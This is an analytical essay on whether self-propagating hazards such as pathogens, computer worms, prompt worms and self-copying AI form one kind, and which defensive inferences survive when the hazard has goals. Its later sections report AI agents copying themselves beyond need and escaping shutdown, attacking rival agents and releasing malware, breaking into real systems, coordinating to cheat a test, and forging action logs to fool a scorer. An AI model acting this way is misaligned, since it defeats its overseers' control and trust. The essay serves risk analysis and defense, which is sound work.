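The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made the best-known argument against kinds of this sort in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). His example is jade, which is really two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Kim asks us to imagine that millions of jade samples have all been green, and that we then discover they were all jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore combines two claims, one about each mineral, and evidence for one does not support the other.

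If we ignored this, evidence would be far too easy to get. Suppose we define a "codeflu" as anything that is either Code Red or influenza. Many tests have shown that rebooting a computer clears Code Red from its memory. If those tests supported the claim that rebooting the host removes any codeflu, they would also support the absurd claim that rebooting the host removes influenza.

One objection to Kim is that any class can be divided in two. All emeralds are either African or non-African, yet we draw conclusions about one group from the other. Kim replies that emeralds from different continents are alike in the respects that matter, whereas jadeite and nephrite differ in the microstructure that determines how minerals behave. His main target was psychology, where he argued that if pain depends on different physical mechanisms in humans and Martians, a law about human pain gives us no reason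 to expect the same of Martians. McClamrock rejects that conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*. But whether or not Kim was right about pain, we can ask of any proposed kind whether evidence about some members supports conclusions about the others.

Under one law of spread, new infections are proportional to the number of infected hosts times the share of hosts still susceptible. This law fitted the second version of Code Red because that worm chose addresses at random. The fit is not evidence that the law holds for influenza, which depends on how people mix, or even for Code Red II, which exploited the same flaw but mostly tried nearby addresses. Computer worms alone are therefore already a mixed class for the purposes of this law, comparable to jade.

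Other results hold for every self-propagating hazard and can be derived without observing any of them. For example, it follows from arithmetic that if each copy leaves more than one successor on average, and this average stays constant, the number of copies grows exponentially. Surveyors likewise know that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees without having to measure other triangles. So what is true of all self-propagating hazards owes little to evidence about any of them, and what we learn by observing one may not apply to another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use some of these hazards as evidence about others. Past outbreaks do provide a list of conditions to check in a new hazard, such as whether its copies search independently.

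### How the seven cases differ

The table compares the cases on six properties that affect how a hazard spreads and how people can stop it. Influenza represents the laboratory pathogens.

| Hazard | What copies inherit | Where variation comes from | Time from one infection to the next | What a host must provide | Can hosts become immune? | Does it have goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | RNA | Copying errors and exchanged strands | A few days | Living cells | Yes, until the virus changes | No |
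| Morris worm | Code | People | Minutes | One of two types of computer | Yes, if every way in is closed | No |
| Code Red and Slammer | Code | People | About 33 minutes for Code Red, 8.5 seconds for Slammer | Flawed Microsoft software | Yes, with one patch | No |
| Older computer viruses | Code | People, and disguises that people program | Not measured | Programs, documents or disks that users share | Yes, if users keep up protection | No |
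| Stuxnet | Code | New versions from its authors | Not measured | Windows, plus certain controllers for the sabotage | Yes, with patches | Only its authors did |
| Prompt worm | Text | Rewording by AI agents | Not measured | An agent that follows the text | Partly, through settings and warnings | Not the text, but the agents can pursue them |
| AI copying its weights | Weights, harness and saved files | Changes to any of these | 30 to 60 minutes for a successful copy in Palisade's tests | Enough computing power and a way in | Partly, since a patch may close only one route | It can pursue one |

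The best comparison for a self-propagating hazard depends on the question, and the cases do not divide neatly into biology and software. A prompt worm is software, but it varies without anybody editing it, so in that respect it is more like influenza than Slammer. Influenza, however, resembles Slammer in having no goals. For predicting whether a filter for fixed text will keep working against a prompt worm, influenza vaccines are a better guide than Code Red.

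The largest numerical difference is in speed. If influenza takes three days to pass from one person to the next, the Slammer worm spread about 30,000 times as fast. That difference matters a great deal to defenders, but it may not affect whether the two belong to the same kind. Members of a kind can differ in other ways, as gold in a ring differs from gold in a bank vault.

### Are computer viruses alive?

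Another way to group these hazards as one kind would be to count them all as living things. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, compared computer viruses with a list of nine properties of life, and they fit several well. A virus contains a description of itself, interacts with its surroundings, stops working if it loses a part, and works on many different machines. Viruses also grow in number, and at the time the number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year.

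Spafford had doubts about three other properties. The computer does the work of reproduction, so calling the virus self-reproducing is a bit like saying that the blueprints of a photocopier reproduce themselves. A virus has no metabolism either, because the computer would use as much electricity running a game. And viruses did not evolve, since programmers made every change, and even the viruses that disguised each copy were following a human design. Spafford knew of two strains of a Macintosh virus that combined into new forms, but these usually could not reproduce. He concluded that computer viruses are not alive.

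The points about reproduction and metabolism would count against influenza too, because the host cell supplies the virus's energy and most of its machinery. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) answers a similar objection about AI by noting that no known organism builds itself without help from its environment. The point about evolution is stronger, because influenza and the computer viruses of 1994 do differ in that respect.

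Spafford thought a virus that could evolve was conceivable, but that it would be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected and might not find enough computers able to run it. This was a good prediction, since the model that Palisade's agents copied most often takes up 119 gigabytes, and a shortage of suitable machines is one of the main limits on its spread. It is still uncertain whether such systems would evolve.

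### Would AI replicators evolve?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will shape AI whatever material it is made of. Selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, and according to the AI Safety Book, AI development is likely to meet these conditions. Companies adapt AI agents to many purposes, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Suppose one agent is instructed "don't break the law" and another "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options, so it will tend to do better, and competitors will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish, meaning that they further their own propagation at the expense of others. He adds that several AI generations could pass in a few minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime.

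The main reply comes from the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. They accept that selection can work in computers, and Boudry calls it perfectly "substrate-neutral" in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). But in *The Selfish Machine?*, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, depending partly on how far someone directs it. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to the domestication of animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and companies can likewise choose AIs that are helpful and unaggressive, even in a competitive market.

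This is a good answer as long as companies can recognize the traits they want. Breeders can select only for what they observe, and an AI that behaves well only during tests would pass as easily as one that always behaves well. The comparison also requires people to control which AIs get copied. They do in most of Hendrycks's scenario, where companies do much of the copying, so at first his AIs are replicators but not self-propagating hazards. An AI system that copied itself onto stolen computers would be more like a feral dog than a domestic one. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) has the same limit, because it assumes that people control which programs count as fit.

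Without human breeders, evolution would still need variation. Hintze points out that an AI that makes exact copies of its weight file replicates but cannot evolve. He therefore tested a different method on very small language models, with a text as the genome. A computer runs the text as a program, which trains a new model to repeat the text. The computer then prompts the new model, and the model's output becomes the genome of the next generation. The text serves both as instructions and as something to copy, like the description in von Neumann's automaton.

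The smallest genome was 1,791 bytes long. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and mutations left the other 17 unable to reproduce. At that rate, parents must average at least 60/43, or about 1.4, offspring each to keep the line from dying out. If errors were equally common per byte, a genome ten times as long would be copied exactly less than 4 percent of the time.

Hintze tested whether offspring could inherit a mutation by adding comments to the program. A computer copies comments but never runs them. In one offspring, "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same change. Selection improved the small models and adapted them to narrow niches. Five of nine leading AI models could write a working replicator of this type when asked. But passing on a large model's abilities by training its successor takes billions of tokens and days of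 GPU time, and Hintze considers it infeasible for now. He also found that selection reduces mutation, and a language model, unlike any organism, could reduce its own mutation rate to zero.

These results make evolution unlikely for a system that spreads only by copying its weights exactly. But such a system can still pass on changes in its other files. Palisade's agents each arranged their files and startup scripts differently, and the next agent had to work with the result. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three ways an AI system might improve: Darwinian (selection among existing variants), Lamarckian (inheritance of what earlier systems learned) and agent-directed (the agent decides where to search for improvements). Zhou and Freeman's small model is an example of Lamarckian improvement, because it set up devices more reliably when it had notes from earlier instances.

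The experiments so far have been too short to reveal much evolution. The longest chain in the Toronto experiment was seven generations, and nobody selected among rival versions of the worm. Evolution is a more immediate concern for prompt worms, whose wording changes as agents pass it on. An AI that improves its own files could also change quickly, but the changes would depend on what it was trying to achieve, so we could not predict them well from how influenza evolves.

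### A kind, a label or neither

There is a good case that self-propagating hazards are a kind defined by how they grow. *Dynamical Kinds and their Discovery* (Jantzen, 2016) groups systems by their dynamical symmetries, which are changes that have the same result whether we make them before or after letting time pass. Suppose a worm has 100 copies and doubles every hour. There will be 600 copies after an hour whether we triple them at the start or at the end. This works at any constant growth rate, so all hazards in their exponential phase belong to one dynamical kind, whether they double in seconds or days.

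The kind divides once hosts run short. Jantzen shows that systems with logistic growth belong together if they have the same upper limit, however much their growth rates differ. We can write the SIS model in the same form, with i as the infected share:

i′ = (λ − γ) × i × (1 − i/c), where c = 1 − 1/R0

The upper limit, c, depends only on R0. A disease and a worm that both have an R0 of 3 therefore belong to the same kind, even if one infection lasts five days and the other five minutes, while two worms with R0s of 3 and 5 belong to different kinds. Researchers could test for such kinds without knowing the equations, by starting two outbreaks on identical isolated networks, one from a single copy and the other from several, and plotting one outbreak's size against the other's. If growth is exponential, the plot is a straight line.

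Nobody has made mirror bacteria, but we could predict some of their behavior from their membership in this kind. If each bacterium were three times as likely to divide as to die, the lineage of a single escaped bacterium would have a one in three chance of dying out, the same as for a virus with an R0 of 3. If the lineage survived its early generations, it would grow exponentially until something limited it. But we could not predict from membership alone whether mirror bacteria would divide faster than they died, or what harm they would do. The kind is also too broad to be a kind of hazard, because money earning compound interest has the same symmetry.

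Kim's argument suggests instead that "self-propagating hazard" is a mere label, like "jade". If so, knowing that mirror bacteria belong to the class would tell us nothing about them beyond the definition. We would have to start from a narrower kind, such as bacteria, and expect heat and antibiotics to kill the mirror versions too. But membership in the class does tell us something about growth, because the same extinction formula applies to viruses and bacteria. The narrower kind may also be a less reliable guide than this argument implies, since many antibiotics might fail against mirror bacteria.

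Norton's *Analogy* (2011) would let us do without a natural kind, as long as each inference has its own supporting fact. For example, the molecules in a mirror bacterium are mirror images of ordinary ones, and the two versions respond identically to anything that has no handedness. Heat has none, so it should kill a mirror bacterium as well as it kills an ordinary one. Most antibiotics do have a handedness, so this fact doesn't assure us that they would work. Bacteria are a natural kind, but we could not have told from that alone that the prediction about heat is better supported than one about antibiotics.

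Norton's position is the most reliable one for deciding what to do, and it is compatible with what is right about the dynamical kind, because when two hazards grow by the same rule, that shared rule is a fact that warrants inferences from one to the other. The drawback is that we can't predict anything until we know a relevant fact, and early in an outbreak we may know only that copies are causing copies. Defenders would then have good reason to count cases, estimate the growth rate and act before the number of cases doubles again, but not to assume that last year's remedy will work.

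## Which inferences carry over, and which fail when the hazard has goals

A remedy that worked against one hazard can fail against a new one that works differently, or against the same hazard if it changes its behavior to get around the remedy. A goal-directed hazard, which chooses among actions by their expected effect on an outcome, can change its behavior before the defense is in place. Choosing this way doesn't require feelings or a wish to survive. A chess program does it, and so would an AI agent that copied itself to other servers because somebody had told it to keep a website running.

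### What AI systems have done unasked

The replication experiments of 2026 measured whether AI systems could spread when people told them to. Air and colleagues call this "capability" and distinguish it from "propensity", whether a system tries to spread.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily 21 models copy themselves when their instructions never mention copying. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers managed together, and could start more copies of itself with a single command. One task was to keep response times acceptable during heavy traffic, and the other was to keep the service available while an automatic process shut copies down. Every model attempted each task ten times. For six of the models, the table gives the share of trials in which the model started more copies than the researchers considered necessary.

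| Model | Heavy traffic | Copies being shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32b, with reasoning | 80% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

The paper concludes that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. "Uncontrolled" seems too strong, because engineers normally handle heavy traffic by starting extra copies of a service, and the agents were told to take "appropriate measures". The Claude and OpenAI models also ran on their companies' own servers, so a copy of the agent did not include the weights. Still, models often copied themselves to achieve an assigned goal, and often made more copies than they needed. Results on one task did not reliably predict results on the other, since Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly swapped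 ranks.

The paper claims that a threat of shutdown can make agents ignore limits. The researchers repeated the traffic task with four models, first forbidding them to use cluster resources and then adding that an agent that failed would be shut down. o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials with the ban alone and in three with the threat added, a difference that could easily be chance. The other three models copied themselves no more often with the threat than without it. The results with the ban alone are more revealing, because Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten trials, although the paper's text says that the Claude models complied perfectly.

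Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which each run gave three agents, all copies of one Claude model, four hours to rewrite the same program. The researchers gave them incompatible instructions by telling each to use a different programming language, and did not mention the other agents. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs. They locked rivals' accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rivals' programs, and released self-replicating malware. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents wrote the self-replicating programs to finish an assigned job, and did not copy themselves in this experiment.

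The largest case came from ordinary testing at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a week in July when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they installed software from a shared server, and one agent used that server to leave messages. More than 50 agents joined this message board within hours, and about 1,200 within five days. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test scored their work. Of the 533 agents that had joined the board well before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly took part.

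That figure comes from a board that attracted agents already looking for ways to cheat, usually because their task was impossible. They were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, so the figure does not mean that nine in ten agents would join any such attack. A plan spread among these agents, but METR describes no agent copying itself. "Mind viruses" spread in a similar way in the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, but here nobody had set out to study the spread.

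In all three cases, the goal came from the task. Anthropic also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise in four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces such behavior to training that rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. There is some evidence of a different motive. Air and colleagues cite work by Meinke and others in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning they would be replaced. But an assigned goal is enough to make a hazard respond to defenders.

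### Six inferences

The table lists six inferences that people draw from pathogens and worms, with the fact that warrants each one in Norton's sense.

| Inference | Fact that warrants it | Does it survive goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Early action is worth more than late action | Each copy adds to the rate of copying | Mostly |
| Removing the source is not enough | Each copy has what it needs to make more | Yes |
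| Immunizing a share 1 − 1/R0 of hosts stops the spread | The hazard reaches immune and susceptible hosts alike | No |
| Isolating visible cases works | Little enough transmission happens before detection | Only if it holds however the hazard behaves |
| Protecting hubs works | The hazard spreads along fixed, uneven links | Only if the hazard cannot do without the hubs |
| Past frequency predicts future risk | The process behind past cases has not changed | No, if the hazard can see the defense |

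### Early action and removing the source

If the number of copies doubles every day, removing one today prevents as much spread as removing two tomorrow. This arithmetic does not depend on why the copies appear, so it applies to AI agents as well as to influenza. If OpenAI had closed the message board in its first few hours, it would have had to deal with about 50 agents instead of 1,200.

Goals can complicate the decision about when to act, however. Suppose a hazard has eight copies today and will have sixteen tomorrow, and defenders can find four of them now or all sixteen tomorrow. Against Code Red, they should remove the four at once, because the remaining copies cannot learn from the removal. Goal-directed copies that exchange messages might work out how defenders found the first four and change whatever gave them away, so it may be better to wait a day and remove all sixteen. Security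 teams face the same choice with human intruders. A goal-directed hazard could also keep its numbers low on purpose, so a small count would not prove that defenders had found it early.

Goals strengthen the case that removing the source is not enough. In Zhang and colleagues' shutdown task, an agent could escape by creating a separate installation that the shutdown process did not control, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven of ten trials. The agent that founded OpenAI's message board had a designated successor, which later organized much of the work. The exception is a hazard whose copies all depend on something central, as WannaCry's did, though a hazard with goals could look for a substitute.

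### Immunizing a known share

With an R0 of 3, immunizing two thirds of hosts stops a virus because two thirds of its contacts are wasted. A hazard that can recognize immune hosts does not have to waste them. Let s be the susceptible share of hosts, and a the share of immune hosts that the hazard recognizes and skips. If it uses the saved attempts on other hosts, the share of its attempts that reach a susceptible host is:

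s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − a))

When a is zero, this is just s, as in the standard models. With s at one third and a at one half, it rises from one third to one half, and each copy leaves 1.5 successors instead of 1. The spread stops only when R0 times this share is no more than 1, which for an R0 of 3 requires the following:

| Immune hosts the hazard can recognize | Immune share needed to stop the spread |
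|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Half | 80% |
| Nine in ten | 95% |
| All | 100% |

Immunity still protects the hosts that have it, but hosts without it lose the kind of indirect protection that a vaccinated population gives to people who cannot be vaccinated.

A worm without goals can still skip immune hosts if its author gives it a list of vulnerable machines in advance. A hazard with goals can compile that list as it spreads, and can also find ways to infect hosts that were immune. The Toronto worm worked out new attacks from published security advisories, so a computer that was safe from it one day might have been vulnerable the next.

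### Isolation when the hazard can hide

By Fraser's criterion, isolating people with symptoms ends an outbreak if θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms, is below 1/R0. The biology of SARS kept θ low. A hazard that can hide can partly control θ, and if it finishes copying itself before it does anything noticeable, θ is 1. Isolation then prevents no transmission, and with an R0 of 3 each copy still makes three more on average.

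Hiding usually has a cost, though, because a cautious copy has to work more slowly. The number of successors a copy leaves before detection is its rate of copying multiplied by the time it goes unnoticed. Suppose that a hazard can behave in three ways:

| Behavior | Copies per day | Days before detection | Copies made before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and conspicuous | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
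| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Very cautious | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |

If defenders had seen only fast copies and measured 0.75 successors per copy, they would be right to expect isolation to end an outbreak of a worm with fixed rules. But a goal-directed hazard could switch to moderate behavior and leave two successors per copy. Isolation therefore works against it only if the last column stays below 1 for everything the hazard might do, including behavior nobody has yet observed. In this example, defenders could achieve that by detecting moderate copies in less than a day. Detecting the conspicuous copies faster would not help.

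AI agents have already tried to control what an observer can see. In Anthropic's experiment, Opus 4.8 gave its kill script a random name and made it look like a system monitor, so that rivals would be less likely to find and stop it. The agents on OpenAI's message board had found how to produce flags without exploiting anything, but believed the scorer would read a record of their actions and disqualify them. So they developed a way to run one command while the record showed another. METR found false entries of this kind in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the entries it noticed were small tests, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

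These agents aimed to fool a check that did not exist, which they had inferred from the paper that describes ExploitGym. A published criterion can change how an AI agent behaves even if nobody applies it, whereas a health authority can publish its criteria for isolating influenza patients without affecting the virus.

A hazard that hides from one kind of observer may still be visible to another. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, so a monitor that read it could have caught what a monitor of actions alone would miss. But reading the reasoning is not reliable. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated while it attacked real systems. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor on the transcript, this reasoning led the monitor to conclude that there was no real harm. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight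 in that case, so a model's mistaken or biased reasoning can delay detection even when the model isn't trying to hide.

### Protecting hubs

Balthrop and his co-authors pointed out that a worm's author can get around protected hubs by choosing a different network for the worm to spread through. An AI agent could make the same choice during an outbreak, once it learned that defenders were watching the hubs.

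A hazard may also replace the hubs it loses. On OpenAI's message board, the founder's successor issued nearly 20 percent of all assignments on 9 July. Two days later its share was about 5 percent, because it had become less active and other coordinators had taken over. Removing it on 10 July might have slowed the agents for a while but probably would not have stopped them. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. But the agents had also found little of use at Hugging Face by then, so losing the coordinators only partly explains the drop.

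Defenders can do better by protecting what the hazard depends on, whether or not that has many links. In the Toronto experiment, infected machines without a GPU depended on those that had one. OpenAI's agents depended on the server they used for messages. This protection has to be in place early, because the agents later obtained administrator rights on that server and also had other, smaller message boards.

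### Two sites and one guard

Suppose that an AI system might try to copy itself into one of two data centers. A copy would cause $100 million of damage at the larger one and $60 million at the smaller one. The owner has one guard, who stops any attempt at the site where he is posted. In the past, 80 percent of attempts were at the larger site. If that share is fixed, the expected loss per attempt is:

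Guard at the larger site: 20% × $60 million = $12 million

Guard at the smaller site: 80% × $100 million = $80 million

Against a worm that picks addresses at random, the owner should post the guard at the larger site. But an opponent who can see the guard there will attack the smaller site every time, making the loss $60 million per attempt, five times the estimate. Moving the guard to the smaller site would raise the loss to $100 million.

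The owner can improve on both by choosing the guard's post at random each day and keeping it secret. Let p be the probability that he is at the larger site. An opponent who knows p, but not where the guard is today, expects to cause 100(1 − p) in damage at the larger site and 60p at the smaller one, and will choose whichever is higher. The owner does best by making the two equal:

100(1 − p) = 60p, so p = 0.625

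The expected loss is now $37.5 million wherever the opponent goes, which is much less than $60 million but still more than three times the original estimate. The calculation does not use the 80 percent figure.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security estimated the risk of bioterrorism with an event tree, which breaks an attack into steps, such as choosing an agent and a target, and gives each step a probability. The National Research Council reviewed this work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and judged event trees insufficient by themselves because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions to achieve their objectives. The 80 percent in the data center example is also the probability of an adversary's choice. It describes what the opponent did before the guard was posted, and posting the guard changes that probability.

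Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that even a well-calibrated expert's probabilities can lead to a bad decision. Attackers can research their options before they act, and may know things that the defenders' experts do not. The same would apply to an AI agent that had spent days exploring a company's network.

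Past frequencies are still useful for accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby could base an estimate on past laboratory infections because a virus does not look for the laboratory with the weakest precautions. Past frequencies are also useful against an opponent who cannot observe the defense or has no alternative target.

Counting cases is also harder with AI systems, because copies of one model tend to act alike. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. A thousand uneventful runs in similar circumstances may therefore provide little more evidence than one, and a new situation could change the behavior of every copy at once. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also warns that misbehavior triggered by a particular situation may be correlated across copies.

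### Pathogens adapt too

A biologist could object that this contrast is too neat, because epidemiologists cannot treat their parameters as constants either. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and influenza changes enough to escape last year's vaccine. If health authorities isolate everyone with symptoms, variants that spread before symptoms appear have an advantage, so θ can rise without anybody choosing it.

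This is a good reason not to assume that a hazard without goals will stay the same. But natural selection can only favor variants that already exist and are already leaving more offspring. It cannot prepare for a vaccine that nobody has used yet. Suppose that a variant of a virus would resist next year's vaccine but meanwhile spreads 10 percent less well than the ordinary form. After 20 rounds of infection, its numbers relative to the ordinary form have fallen to:

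0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Selection has removed most copies of the resistant variant just before resistance would have become useful. Some might survive by luck, or the same mutation might arise again later. A goal-directed hazard that read about the vaccine could keep a resistant copy in reserve and release it when vaccination began.

The agents on OpenAI's message board also accepted losses for a later gain. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks, for example by trying to take down the program they were supposed to exploit, so that others could learn how the system responded. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and urged them to volunteer. The agents designed these experiments for a problem they had met that week. Evolution can also produce self-sacrifice, as in bees that die when they sting, but only as an inherited habit that has proved useful over many generations.

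Foresight matters less when defenders can act faster than the hazard can plan, or when all of the hazard's options are bad. For example, planning would not help an AI system if the machines it needed to run on were scarce worldwide. Foresight matters most when a defense depends on secrecy, a fixed test or the hazard's past behavior.

### The rogue replication model

In 2024 METR set out a "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI agents outside anyone's control acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. Air and colleagues note that this model treats such agents as a separate threat from the people who might misuse AI. Unlike a worm that steals computing power, these agents could also rent it.

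An agent that earns the money to run itself still has something like an R0. Suppose a copy rents a GPU for $1.50 an hour and earns $3 an hour from scams or paid work. It saves $252 a week, enough to rent a GPU for a new copy's first week. If copies last three weeks on average, each pays for three new copies and the population grows. If payment companies and hosts shut copies down after five days on average, each pays for only about 0.7 of a new copy and the population shrinks.

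Critics of the model focus on the rental of computing power. They argue that preventing every online crime is hopeless, but that stopping criminals from paying for large amounts of computing power should be easier. Others doubt this, because it would mean policing everyone who rents a machine with eight GPUs. The critics are probably right about very large AI models, which may not fit on one such machine. But Qwen3.6-27B needs only a single GPU, and the GPU's owner would have to notice one small customer among many.

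In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address but could not find cryptocurrency to pay for one. The lack of money did not stop the attack, because the model found a free email service, used it to open an account on PyPI, a public library of software, and uploaded a malicious package that 15 systems installed. The model was not trying to replicate, so the incident gives no direct estimate of how well a rogue agent would do.

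Another criticism is that autonomous replication is a low bar. Most people could rent a server and install software on it, and they are not considered a threat to civilization. On this view, the ability is useful mainly as a benchmark. A model that cannot replicate is unlikely to be directly dangerous by itself, but one that can may not be dangerous either. Defenders of the threat model reply that a population of capable agents would have a vast supply of skilled labor and no human employees for the authorities to trace. This reply depends on the agents' goals and on how skilled they already are, since replication would add more agents without making each one more skilled.

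### AI safety levels

Anthropic modeled the AI safety levels in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on biosafety levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of AI capability and the precautions each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the precautions in place in time. One capability that would trigger the third level, ASL-3, was autonomous replication and adaptation.

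Staff should check that a barrier exists before relying on it. This lesson from biosafety applies whether or not the hazard has goals. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions said that the model had no Internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. OpenAI likewise believed that it had isolated its agents from one another. Staff at the CDC made a comparable mistake with anthrax and Ebola samples in 2014.

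Assigning a level is harder for a model than for a microbe. Researchers who study an influenza virus in ferrets may misjudge how it would behave in people, but the virus cannot detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". A low score could then mean either that the model is safe or that it behaved differently because it was being tested. The ExploitGym agents spent days studying how their test worked, although they were not trying to appear weak.

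The 2026 version of the policy also stopped defining future safety levels by lists of required controls, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid". Anthropic now asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. This suits a hazard that can react, because a good argument has to cover what the model might do in response to each control. But an inspector can check a list more easily than an argument, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment. A short list of barriers that somebody outside the company tests regularly would be a sensible addition.

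Anthropic dropped replication as a trigger for stricter precautions in two steps. In October 2024, it made replication a "checkpoint", which would prompt further tests and faster preparation but not automatically require stricter precautions. The company explained that it had used replication partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of replication it had first considered called for ASL-3. The February 2026 policy left replication out of its thresholds, which now cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with extensive access, and the automation of research. None of the three updates that Anthropic lists up to May 2026 restored it.

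OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put autonomous replication among the company's "research categories", which could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Air and colleagues point out that autonomous replication therefore no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include being unable to shut down a model, and a model with copies on other people's machines might well meet that definition.

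There was a good case for removing replication as an automatic trigger, because a self-copying spam bot does not need the same precautions as a model that can help make a biological weapon. Anthropic's sabotage threshold, which refers to "goal-directed operation and subterfuge", is closer to what makes an AI system hard to defend against.

But the change also removed a useful warning. A developer can usually end a failure on its own servers by switching the model off, but not once copies are running elsewhere. Replication therefore makes every other failure harder to reverse. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic dropped the threshold in the same month that it released Opus 4.6, which later installed another model on a hacked machine in most of Palisade's runs. A better rule would still base the level of precaution mainly on harm, but would require any developer whose model can replicate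 to show how it would find and stop copies that had reason to hide.
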